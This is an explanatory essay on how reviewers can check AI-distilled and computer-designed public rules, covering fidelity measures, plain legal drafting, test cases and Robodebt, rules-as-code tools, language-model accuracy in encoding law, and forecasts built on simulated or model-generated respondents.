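When a policy picks one action from a list, the usual measure of fidelity is a simple proportion, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines as

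F = (situations in which both policies choose the same action) ÷ (all situations tested).

The test result depends on which situations are included. A short rule that makes one different choice may lead to situations the original policy never reached, so testing the rule only on the original's history can make it look better than it is. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for distilling policies into rules, addresses this by querying the original policy as it collects data, and warns that the rules may match the policy less closely without such access. A public body that buys a planner therefore needs a contract that lets reviewers query the planner.

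For a policy that divides money or resources, the natural measure is the average gap between the shares the two policies give. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* reports this measure in enough detail to show its main weakness. The study simulates a network of 50 participants, each of whom has a pool that they share with their neighbours. In the simplest version, everyone has four neighbours, so five participants share each pool.

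To find out which inputs most affected the trained planner's allocations, the researchers set each input to zero in turn. The participants' accumulated resources had the largest effect. The researchers then described each allocation as a mixture of three simple rules: equal shares, shares in proportion to contributions, and giving the whole pool to the participant at its centre. They sorted the pools into 14 bands by the average wealth of their members and gave each band one fixed set of weights for the three rules. In the poorest band, the mixture is about 55% proportional, 40% equal and 4% for the participant at the centre. In the next band, it is 95% proportional.

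Across all the cases, the mixture differs from the planner by an average of 0.007 of the pool per participant, which is very small compared with an equal share of 0.2. But in the poorest band, the average error is 0.070, or about a third of an equal share. This band contains a twentieth of the cases and accounts for about half of the total error. Errors there are also likely to do the most harm, because a participant whose resources fall too low can no longer contribute. A reviewer who saw only the overall average would conclude that the rule was accurate for everyone.

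*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) makes a similar point about financial trading, where a few large price changes can account for most of the profit. A simple policy could match the original on all the quiet days and still miss those changes. The paper therefore gives more weight to situations where the choice of action affects the reward more. This is an improvement, but it may not be enough for a public rule, because the reward is whatever the designers chose to maximise, and an error that ruins one household could have almost no effect on it.

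### When the short rule does better than the original

The fixed bands worked well where everyone had the same number of neighbours, but badly on uneven networks. The researchers therefore wrote a second mixture that also depends on how many connections the participant at the centre of each pool has. They tested it on newly generated networks for 20,000 steps, whereas each training run of the planner had lasted 200. The second mixture kept cooperation high on all four types of network. The planner's results got worse over time on two of them, perhaps because it had learned quirks of its training networks that the simpler rule left out.

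This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how people would respond, because the simulated participants use a fixed formula to copy neighbours who are doing better. The second mixture is also not very short, with 46 rows of three weights each when written out.

The study also doesn't independently support the idea behind Koster and colleagues' formula. The planner learned successfully in seven of eight training runs when it began by imitating a set of simple rules that included a version of that formula, but all eight runs failed when the researchers left that rule out. They switched off the imitation halfway through training, but the planner may still have kept some of what it had copied.

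### Formulas, points tables, trees and lists

The same policy can take several forms on paper, which are hard to follow in different ways.

| Form | What the reader does | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Puts in the numbers and calculates | Powers, many variables, terms with definitions elsewhere |
| Points table | Adds up points for each characteristic and compares the total with a threshold | Many rows, and exceptions that override the total |
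| Decision tree | Answers yes-or-no questions until one branch ends in a result | Depth, and questions about unfamiliar measurements |
| Ordered list | Reads down and applies the first line that fits | Length, since each line applies only if all the earlier ones failed |

The formula for the common pool is short, but few people can raise 0.9 to the power of 22 in their heads. As an ordered list, it could read:

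1. If the field is full, give each player a quarter of the flowers.
2. Otherwise, if the field holds fewer than 169 flowers, share them in proportion to what each player returned in the last round.
3. Otherwise, use the formula.

This list changes no offer by more than about three flowers, and in most situations nobody needs the formula. But the list has an exception that the formula does not, and its last line refers back to the formula, so readers need both when the pool is between 169 and 200.

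Any of these forms is harder to follow if the rule depends on past events. The distilled rule needs only the last round's returns, which the players can see on their screens. The planner's network has a memory of the whole game, and the number of possible histories grows with every round. To check an offer that depended on every earlier round, a player would need a complete record of the game.

Shortening a rule usually reduces its fidelity to the original model. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) distils networks into ordered lists of clauses. When swinging up a two-link pendulum, an eleven-clause list scored −87.2 and the network scored −84.3, where a score closer to zero is better. Longer lists matched the networks more closely in every task, but in a task with eight inputs, fidelity levelled off lower than in the simpler tasks.

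A longer rule is not always more faithful, though. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a network that controls a power grid into a single tree with 100 endpoints and a depth of 18. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test situations, while a collection of 100 larger trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, did so in only 63.3%. A reviewer should therefore not accept an unreadable description just because its size suggests accuracy.

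There is much less evidence on how well people can use these forms. The SILVER study tested a tree on 30 people, all trained in reinforcement learning. *ReShap* (2026) gave participants four cases to run through a tree, with inputs such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615". Someone might answer correctly without knowing what the rule is about. ORCAID used a language model to judge how readable its rules were, and says that it still needs to establish whether people would agree. None of these studies compares the four forms on people without technical training, so an agency that wants to know which form suits its public will have to test them.

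### Putting the rule into words

The rule eventually has to be written as a legal text, which can make even a simple rule hard to follow. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) tested which features of contracts make them hard to understand. They gave people without legal training either the original wording or a version that changed certain features but kept the meaning. The worst feature was centre-embedding, which means putting a clause or a long definition in the middle of a sentence. Rare words such as "lessee" also made the text harder, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, but the passive voice and unusual capital letters did not.

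A badly drafted version of the pool rule might read: "A player who returned flowers in the previous round (a round being one offer and the returns that follow it, including any return of zero) receives a proportional share." The reader has to remember the player while working through the definition. Finishing the sentence first and defining a round in the next one fixes this.

MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that non-lawyers recalled about 38% of a legal text and between 45% and 50% of a plain version. In a later study, lawyers recalled about 45% of the legal text and more than 50% of the plain one. Lawyers also rated the plain contracts as equally enforceable, which weakens the common defence that legal language must be complicated to be safe.

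These gains are worthwhile, and the plain wording keeps the original meaning. Still, people who read the plain version forgot at least half of it. Parents and taxpayers also have to apply a rule to a case, which is different from remembering a contract. *What did I sign?*, an earlier experiment on contracts, found that people with less language experience understood less, but that legal wording did not hurt them more than others. Plain wording should therefore help everyone, but it probably won't close the gap between people with more and less language experience.

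Drafters seem to write this way because they think laws should sound like laws. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, asked ordinary people to write either a law against a crime or a description of such a law for tourists. Centre-embedding appeared in 54.6% of the sentences in the laws and 25.7% of those in the descriptions. Adams Drafting's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, a post on a contracts blog, objects that laws are a more constrained kind of prose than stories or descriptions, which could explain the difference. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns why people write this way, not whether it makes the text harder to read. Either way, an agency could ask its drafters to describe the rule to a visitor first, and then see how much they need to add.

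### Adopting the simple rule or explaining the complex one

An institution can adopt a distilled rule in place of the original, or keep the original and publish the distilled rule as an explanation. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) draws the same distinction, calling a model interpretable if its own workings are transparent and explainable if people need an external method or a stand-in to account for its results.

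Fidelity matters much more if the institution keeps the original planner than if it adopts the distilled rule. If it adopts the rule, people can read the exact policy that governs them, and how well the rule works matters more than how closely it matches the planner. But if it keeps the planner, the public explanation is wrong wherever the two differ. With a fidelity of 78.3%, for example, the explanation would give the wrong action in more than one situation in five.

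The supplement to the common-pool study's preprint shows that the planner sometimes cut off players who had just returned a sizeable amount, which the distilled rule did not do. Suppose a ministry ran the planner and published the formula as its explanation. A player who had contributed well and then received nothing would see that, under the formula, they should have received a decent offer. Officials could not give this player the true reason, because the formula does not contain it. If such cases were rare, the formula's average fidelity would still look excellent.

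The main argument for keeping the original is that it may work better. In the third experiment, players earned more under the new planner than under the distilled rule. In a fourth, earnings under this planner rose as groups played three games in a row, but no group played under the distilled rule, so it is unclear whether the gap would have grown. In some fields, a small loss of performance could also do serious harm. If a complex policy for allocating ambulances saved many more lives than any simple one, it would be hard to justify giving it up for readability.

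However, what counts as a loss depends on the objective. The new planner's objective was total earnings, and the distilled rule did worse by that standard. A legislator who also cares about equality might well prefer the distilled rule's results. In simulations, Koster and colleagues added a penalty for inequality to the planner's objective and found that stronger penalties made earnings more equal but lower. So the comparison in the third experiment is partly a choice between values, and it would be a mistake to present it as a measure of what is lost by using a readable rule.

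Another objection to simple rules is that people can exploit them, and this formula does have a loophole. When the pool is full, everyone gets 50 flowers. If three players then return 48 each, the pool fills up again, so the fourth player can keep all 50 and receive another 50 in the next round. The rule still did well among players who had read a description of it, but they were strangers playing a short game without professional advice. A complex policy may also have loopholes, and those are harder for reviewers to find and close before adoption.

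On balance, institutions should adopt the distilled rule unless someone can show that the original does much better with real people, by a standard the institution has openly chosen. Before giving up on a simple rule, they should look at where it does worst and try adding one more feature. In the network study, adding the number of connections worked. If an institution does keep the original, it should publish the fidelity for each affected group and the cases with the largest disagreements. When someone challenges a result, officials should look at what the original policy did in that case instead of relying on the summary.

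## Testing the written rule on cases

Once a rule is in writing, a reviewer can find out what it does by applying it to described people and comparing the results with what ought to happen. The reviewer doesn't have to trust anyone's description of the rule, including the one in its own preamble. The method works on an ordinance, a tax schedule or a distilled rule, and it has five steps:

1. Split the text into duties: who, must or may, and what.
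2. Write test cases with their expected results.
3. Encode the rule as a spreadsheet or a program.
4. Run ordinary, boundary and extreme cases.
5. Search automatically for contradictions, gaps and sudden jumps.

### Duties and expected results

Suppose a language model drafts this rule for a council: "The council must pay a grant of 600 to each resident with an income up to 20,000." The rule contains one duty, and writing that duty out shows what is missing. Nobody has a duty to prove or check the income, and the rule doesn't specify whether income means a person's or a household's, before or after tax, or over what period.

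Leahey (2026), in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*, uses software to count the duties in US federal rules by recording an actor, a word such as "must" or "may not", and an action. The 139 rules that agencies proposed in October 2026 contained 1,191 duties, an average of fewer than nine each. Splitting a typical rule into duties by hand is therefore realistic, although a long rule may contain far more.

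The reviewer should write down the expected results before anyone runs the program, because it is easy to justify an output after seeing it. The reviewer should also not be the person who encodes the rule, because someone who misreads a clause will put the same mistake into both the program and the expected results.

### A grant of 600

For the council's grant, a first set of cases could look like this:

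| Case | Income | Expected grant | Income plus grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12,000 | 600 | 12,600 |
| Boundary | 19,999 | 600 | 20,599 |
| Boundary | 20,000 | 600 | 20,600 |
| Boundary | 20,001 | 0 | 20,001 |
| Ordinary | 35,000 | 0 | 35,000 |
| Extreme: a self-employed person with a loss | −3,000 | The council must decide | |

The ordinary cases reveal nothing surprising. The boundary cases show that a resident who earns 20,001 ends up 599 worse off than one who earns 20,000, and would have to earn 20,600 to catch up. The extreme case shows that the drafters have to decide whether a business loss counts as a low income.

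Withdrawing the grant gradually removes the jump. If the council takes away 40 for every 100 of income above 20,000, the grant runs out at 21,500, and a resident always keeps at least 60 of each extra 100 earned. This costs more, because residents between 20,000 and 21,500 also get something. The council could instead start the taper at 18,500 and end it at 20,000, but then a resident on 19,250 would get only 300. Choosing between the two tapers requires a judgment about which group should bear the cost, which arithmetic can't settle.

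The taper may still cause trouble if the same people receive another benefit. Suppose the council also pays a rent supplement of 1,300, which falls by 65 for every 100 of income above 20,000.

| Income | Grant | Rent supplement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 600 | 1,300 | 21,900 |
| 20,500 | 400 | 975 | 21,875 |
| 21,000 | 200 | 650 | 21,850 |
| 21,500 | 0 | 325 | 21,825 |
| 22,000 | 0 | 0 | 22,000 |

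Each taper is harmless alone, but together they take away 105 for every extra 100 earned. A resident whose earnings rise from 20,000 to 21,500 ends up 75 worse off. Starting the grant's taper at 22,000, where the supplement ends, would fix this but cost more. A reviewer will find the problem only by testing the new rule together with existing taxes and benefits.

Real benefits combine in the same way. IPP's *Housing benefits: how should they be reformed?*, an older analysis of the French system, describes households on modest incomes that gained little from returning to part-time work because they lost housing benefit and part of their income support at the same time. The forecast behind the proposal should address whether people turn down work as a result.

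### Searching for cases that nobody thought of

A list of test cases is limited by the imagination of the people who write it. For a rule with one variable, a program can try every whole income from 0 to 100,000 and list the points where a person's total falls. With many variables there are too many combinations to try, so programmers use a solver, which works out by logic whether any combination of facts meets a given condition. The reviewer can have it look for:

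- **contradictions**, where two clauses give the same person different results. A second clause that pays nothing to students conflicts with the grant for a student who earns 12,000, unless the text makes clear which clause takes priority.
- **gaps**, where no clause applies. If residents "below 20,000" get the grant and those "above 20,000" don't, the text does not cover someone who earns exactly 20,000.
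- **sudden jumps**, such as the one at 20,000 in the original grant.

Not everything on the resulting list is a mistake, since a legislature may want a sharp cut-off, such as a minimum age. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) applies this kind of search to existing law. It uses language models to help translate parts of the US tax code into Prolog, a logic programming language, and then looks for inconsistencies.

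For a complicated tax return, nobody may know the right answer in advance. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani Khiabani et al., 2026) addresses this with metamorphic tests, which compare the results for similar people. For the grant, the test could take two residents who are identical except that one earns 100 more, and check that the higher earner never ends up with less. This exposes the jump at 20,000 even if the tester doesn't know how large the grant should be.

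### Robodebt

One well-chosen test case would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt, an automated scheme that Australia's government ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. According to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the fortnightly figure with the income the person had reported. Anyone who didn't supply enough information to explain the difference owed a debt, which the government could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

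In one test case, a woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or 26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The expected debt is zero. Averaging divides the 26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of 1,000 in each fortnight when she had none. If, for illustration, the benefit falls by half of any income above 150 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of 425 a fortnight, or 5,525 in all.

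A tester who checked the rule only on people with the same wage all year would have found no fault, because their average fortnightly income matches their actual income. But many people on benefits don't have steady wages. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed the data for the public inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that the assumption of steady income was especially unlikely to fit students, since the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Test cases should therefore reflect the people the rule will cover.

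The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging. According to Beach, it unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that in 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. On 23 June 2026 the court approved A$475 million in compensation, of which A$35 million goes to the company that funded the case. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* confirms that the compensation is in addition to about A$112 million distributed in 2022.

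This rule was easy to understand, since it relied on simple division by 26. Beach notes that the government kept the scheme going despite legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. A failed test protects people only if someone has the authority to stop the rule and is willing to do so.

### Law written as code

Some public bodies go beyond encoding a rule for a test and maintain a version of the law that computers can run, which supporters call "rules as code". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that New Zealand began the practice in 2018 and that Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since the same year. Most projects are still pilots, and they focus on prescriptive rules such as who qualifies for a benefit and how much tax is due.

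OpenFisca and Catala are two of the best-known tools. OpenFisca is free software in which programmers write taxes and benefits as formulas, so that a user can enter a household's details and calculate the amounts. Catala is a programming language designed for law. Its programs contain the text of the law alongside the code, so a lawyer can compare the two passage by passage. Programmers can also write a general rule and its exceptions separately, as legislators do.

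Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, encoded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which is set out in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The encoding took about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. When they compared their results with OpenFisca's, they found that OpenFisca had left out a provision that exempts families with one child in overseas territories from the income cap. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes this mistake to the official software of the French family benefits agency, but the original paper reports it in OpenFisca.

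French housing benefits were harder to examine. They go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year, according to *Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022). The researchers had no access to Cristal, the government's program for calculating the benefits, so they wrote their own and interviewed the ministry staff who draft the law. In *Rules, Computation and Politics*, they identify three types of small programming choices that had gone unnoticed. The council's grant would require such choices too. For example, a programmer has to decide whether to round an income of 20,000.40 down to 20,000, which determines whether the resident gets 600 or nothing.

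The French tax authority has a better arrangement for testing, in which its lawyers write the test cases. Its tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and the authority calculates tax with a program in a language that dates from 1990, according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022). Researchers have built modern tools for that program, and their version passes all 476 usable test cases for 2018, according to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026). The authority keeps these cases private, but publishing invented cases with each new rule would let outsiders run the same kind of check.

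### How often language models mistranslate the law

Encoding law by hand is slow and error-prone. Bae cites a study in which legally trained coders encoded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Language models can do the work much faster, and their code now usually runs, but it can still be wrong.

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) gives early examples from GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Three of its four translations into code ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule. Two of those three imposed duties on the wrong people, although the code comments in one of them stated the correct result.

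Later studies also show why the number of working programs is a poor measure. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, built a benchmark for turning legal text into Catala. According to *Closing the Loop*, 88.8% of the code they got from GPT-4.1 had valid syntax, which means only that it followed the language's grammar. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), all of Claude's code for a set of legal problems was valid after a repair step, yet 25.5% of its classifications were wrong.

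The best results so far come from tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US federal tax forms and their instructions into programs. They tested the programs on returns that accountants had prepared separately, and counted a return as correct only if every line was right. The table gives the share of correct returns for the 2025 tax year.

| Model | One attempt | After debugging the whole program | After repairing individual lines |
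|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

Both kinds of repair relied on a different set of returns with known answers, so test cases accounted for much of the improvement. Writing a program also helped, since GPT-6 got only 38% of the returns right when it worked them out directly, or 66% with web search.

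For the 2024 tax year, GPT-5.5 got the refund line wrong, and this one error made every return with a refund wrong. A program can also pass every test and still contain errors. The 2024 test returns used 98.6% of the lines on the forms but only 73.1% of the branches, which are the alternative paths through a calculation, such as different treatment for widowed taxpayers, so they could not have caught a mistake in the other branches. A reviewer who hears that a program passed every test should ask what share of the branches the tests covered.

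Tax forms are also easier to translate than most law, because the tax authority writes the instructions for ordinary taxpayers and has already settled many questions of interpretation. Statutes and policy manuals leave more of these questions to the translator. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* found that models needed outside knowledge and human oversight to encode complex rules for US food and health benefits, though it tested models from 2024 and early 2025.

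In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) measured how much translations differ when the law itself is open to argument. Nine models each turned ten provisions of EU law into logical trees, and a solver found every combination of facts on which two trees gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, only about half were logically equivalent.

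Some of these disagreements are useful to a reviewer. Eight models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a particular police system that infers people's race from their faces. They disagreed over an exception in the Act that the European Commission and civil society groups also interpret differently. In a case about consumer contracts, the disagreement arose because one model wrongly required two conditions when either was enough. Comparing the models cannot reveal errors that they share, and two of them made the same mistake elsewhere in that provision. Each model was given only the provision, and adding guidance or case law might have reduced the disagreement.

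Bae shows that a written rule's measured accuracy can depend on the source of the expected results. South Korean law gives small and medium-sized firms a special status, and listed firms state every year whether they have it. Bae wrote the legal test as a program and compared its results with 10,901 of these statements. The program agreed with 89.1% of the statements, but with only 76.8% when the firm's revenue was within 20% of the legal ceiling. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the rule from the provisions that Bae's system had selected, its programs agreed with Bae's program 98.9% of the time, but with the firms' statements only 89.0%.

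Checking the model only against Bae's reading would have given an error rate of about 1% instead of 11%. The true rate is probably in between, because firms can also get their own status wrong. Bae also had to discard a first round of results after the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs, so reviewers should keep the expected results where the model cannot access them.

The Korean rule also shows that test cases need dates. A temporary provision let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018. Including this provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90% for the financial years 2015 to 2017. For a new rule, the reviewer should include test cases for people whose circumstances span the change from the old rule to the new one.

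### What a formal proof establishes

Running cases can show that a rule works for those cases. A formal proof can show that a property holds for every case that the encoded rule allows. For the council's grant with the first taper, a useful property is that a resident who earns more never ends up with less:

if x < y, then x + g(x) < y + g(y), where g(x) is the grant at income x.

Up to 20,000 the grant is constant, so the total rises by 1 for each extra 1 earned. Between 20,000 and 21,500 it rises by 0.60, and above 21,500 by 1 again. The grant has no jump at either boundary, so the total rises at every possible income, including those that no tester would think of trying.

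The proof covers only the property and the rule that someone chose to examine. In the earlier example, the property held for the grant alone but failed once the grant was combined with the rent supplement. It may also fail in the council's software if the code applies a different rule from the one in the proof. For example, if a programmer rounds incomes down to the nearest 100, a resident whose income rises from 20,099 to 20,100 loses 40 of the grant.

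A proof also cannot show that the encoded rule matches the law. Han and colleagues used an AI coding tool to compare 50 randomly chosen lines of a tax program written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference version. The tool proved that 43 were equivalent and found cases where the other seven gave different results. Six were errors by Claude. In the seventh, the reference was wrong because it gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 where the instructions specified $200,000. If Claude's line had contained the same error, the tool would have proved the two equivalent, so someone still has to check the encoded rule against the legal text.

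The facts that go into the program are another source of error. Even a sound proof that Robodebt's software divided annual income correctly would not have made the debts lawful. When Bae examined a sample of the Korean program's disagreements with firms, about 27% seemed to involve firms that had used up a grace period before the data began. Better logic could not have fixed those cases, because the program lacked the facts it needed.

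Some legal terms need judgement, and encoding them can change the law. Suppose the grant is only for residents who have made "reasonable efforts" to find work. A programmer could make this a yes-or-no question for an official to answer, which preserves the meaning but leaves the most important part of the decision outside the proof. Or the programmer could require ten job applications a month, which is easy to test but is a new rule. It would exclude a resident who made nine careful applications while caring for a parent, so the council, not the programmer, should decide whether to adopt it.

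The way officials apply such a term can also change over time. Bae examined German decisions on whether hospitals that perform fewer than a minimum number of certain procedures may keep performing them. Insurers could refuse if they had "justified substantial doubts". Over four years, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that were entitled to continue rose from 34% to 64%. A program that encoded only the minimum would not have captured this change.

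A reviewer can find out how much depends on such terms by running each test case with both possible answers. If the answer on "reasonable efforts" changes the result for most applicants, the reviewer can learn little from the code about who will get the grant. The reviewer then needs to know who will make the judgement, what guidance they will have, and how they would decide a few described cases.

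## Checking the forecast that supports the proposal

Test cases can show that the council's grant and rent supplement together leave some residents worse off when they earn more, but not how many would turn down work as a result. That requires a forecast, which can be wrong even when the rule is clear. When a computer system has designed the rule, the forecast often comes from simulated people. The system searches for the rule that produces the best results in the simulation, so it may find one that works only because the simulation is wrong.

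### What the objective counts and omits

Whether a policy looks successful depends on what its designers chose to measure. In the AI Economist, the simulated economy in which a planner sets tax rates, Zheng and colleagues used two objectives. One multiplies productivity by equality, and the other averages the workers' utilities, giving more weight to workers with low incomes. They also tested the existing Saez formula and a simplified US federal income tax. The Saez formula always scored higher on weighted utility, but the federal tax often scored higher on productivity times equality, especially with ten workers. An official who preferred either one could have justified it by choosing the objective on which it scored higher.

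Productivity is the total money the workers end up with, and equality depends only on how that money is divided, so this objective ignores effort. If every worker doubled their hours to earn 10% more, the score would rise by 10%. The weighted utility objective subtracts labour, but neither objective can include anything the simulation lacks, such as time with children. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the tax schedules also depends on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out.

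A reviewer can list what affected people care about and note whether each item is included in the objective, protected by a constraint, or left out. The reviewer can also ask the designers to score the leading plans on a second objective. If the ranking changes, choosing between those plans is a question of values.

### Democratic AI

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid choosing the objective themselves. Their method, Democratic AI, looks for the rule that most people will vote for. Several of the same researchers later ran the common-pool study, where they imitated the players in a similar way.

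Four people play a game of ten rounds. In each round, one player gets 10 coins and the other three get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the version. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it. The researchers compared their planner with three standard rules:

- **equal shares**: each player gets a quarter of the fund
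- **payment by contribution**: each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in
- **payment relative to means**: the fund is split according to the fraction of their own coins that each player put in, so 5 coins out of 10 earn as much as 1 out of 2.

Under equal shares, a player got back only 0.4 of each coin they put in, and contributions fell as the game went on. Payment by contribution encouraged people to give but preserved the initial inequality. Under payment relative to means, the poorer players soon gave more, but the rich player did not.

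The method has four stages:

1. **Collect.** The researchers recorded about 4,000 people playing pilot games.
2. **Model.** They trained networks to predict how much a player would put in next, and wrote a formula for how players vote.
3. **Optimise.** A planner practised on these simulated players and adjusted its rule to win more of their votes against payment relative to means, which had won a simulated tournament.
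4. **Test.** New groups of people played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

The researchers then added the new data to their models and repeated the cycle. The voting formula was

chance of voting for rule A = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(a − b))),

where a and b are the player's total payouts under rules A and B, divided by the number of coins the player gets each round. If a player's payouts under A are higher by one round's worth of coins, the chance is about 80%. The formula assumes that people vote on their own payouts, allowing for what they started with. Payouts measured this way did help to predict real votes against every rival. The researchers also changed the value of 1.4 over a wide range and got similar rules.

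The planner's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payment by contribution and 54.5% against payment relative to means. The last figure seems slightly wrong. The paper reports 951 of 1,744 votes, but the breakdown in the supplement adds up to 951 of 1,768, or 53.8%. The planner still wins, and a reviewer can find this kind of error in a few minutes by adding up the votes.

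The researchers deliberately gave the planner no memory, so each payout depends only on the current round. This let them draw the whole rule as a surface showing the rich player's share of the fund for every combination of contributions from the rich and poorer players. The rule is similar to one that rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute, except that players get almost nothing back unless they contribute about half. In another test, 62.4% of voters preferred this rule to the decisions of trained human referees, who could take earlier rounds into account.

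### Whether the forecast held for new people

A model can fit its training data and still predict other people's behavior poorly. Koster and colleagues therefore compared their simulated players with 384 new people, some of whom played with coin distributions absent from the training data.

Predicting the final votes is a harder test of the simulated players. The supplement to the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) gives simulated and real votes for 15 comparisons, one for each of three rivals under each of five distributions of coins. The simulated players picked the right winner in 14 of them and missed the real vote share by about five points on average. That average hides variation between comparisons, as the votes against payment relative to means show.

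| Coins per round | Simulated votes for the planner's rule | Real votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The planner's rule was forecast to win narrowly in every version of the game, but it won easily when everyone had the same number of coins and lost when coins were divided most unequally. Koster and colleagues pooled the two most unequal versions and found no reliable difference between the rules, so the loss could be due to chance. Still, the simulation didn't show where the rule would do well or badly, which is what a government would most want to know before applying it to a very unequal population.

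Reviewers should ask to see predicted and actual results side by side for each type of situation, using people whose data the designers did not use. Ideally, these people should have lived under the proposed rule. This is difficult because designers need good models of people to find a good rule, but need data from people living under that rule to train the models. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox and describe a way to deal with it. They start with a random rule, collect votes from real players, improve the rule and repeat with new players. After about seven cycles, this produced a rule that was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

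### Perfectly rational players

Collecting human data is expensive. One substitute, taken from economic theory, is to assume that people maximise their own earnings. Koster and colleagues tested this assumption by training a second planner on simulated players who followed it. When real people tried both planners' rules, 57.2% voted for the one based on human data.

The second planner had learned to neglect the rich player and pay mostly the three poorer ones. Real rich players soon stopped contributing and everyone suffered, even though this policy looks like a safe way to win three votes out of four. Suppose the players get 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and the whole fund goes to the poorer three. Each poorer player receives 11.7 coins if everyone puts in everything, but only 6.4 if the rich player keeps the 10 coins.

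A rational rich player would also stop contributing, so the problem was probably how the researchers modelled rationality. Their simulated players began with a random level of generosity and adjusted it step by step, which may have made them slower to withdraw than real people. When all four players had the same number of coins, the two planners' rules were about equally popular. The assumption may therefore be good enough in some settings, but a reviewer can't know which without testing it on people.

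The AI Economist also did less well with people than in simulation. In the 2020 version, the planner beat the Saez formula by 16% on productivity times equality in simulation, but Zheng and colleagues found the two comparable when paid volunteers played. The researchers had removed trading from the volunteers' game because they could not find a usable interface for it. The volunteers also did things that upset the results, such as blocking others from resources or trapping them in corners. Zheng and colleagues warned against applying such results to real economies, and *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which applied the method to the pandemic, repeats the warning.

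### Language models as stand-ins for the public

A public body can now skip both the experiment and the survey by asking a language model to answer as thousands of described citizens. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured how much such answers are worth in real respondents:

r = V / G

A model is worth V/G respondents, where G is the model's average squared error over many questions and V is the average squared error from asking one random person. A model worth r respondents is as accurate, on average, as a poll of r random people. Across 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. On polls conducted after their training, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, they were worth 7 to 49. A poll of 23 people on a question that splits 60 to 40 is typically off by about 10 points.

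New proposals may be harder to predict than ordinary poll questions. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Morris and colleagues in which simulated answers came within about 4 points on a familiar question but were 9.8 to 18.2 points off on new questions about immigration.

The errors also differ between groups. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave language models the profiles of real US voters and had them guess each person's vote. For the 2020 election, Claude Sonnet 4.6 guessed about 85% of the votes correctly, and its overall result was only 3.1 points off, but its estimates for particular groups were much worse.

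| Group | Error in the estimated Democratic share, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Men | 10.6 points too low |
| Women | 3.5 points too high |
| People with at most a high school education | 10.8 points too low |
| White voters | 4.1 points too low |
| Black voters | less than 1 point |
| Native American voters | 13.5 points too high |

The figure for Native American voters is uncertain because it is based on only 89 people. The error for men is more certain because it was between 8 and 11 points in all three elections studied. The model exaggerated real differences, making the gap between men and women about three times its true size.

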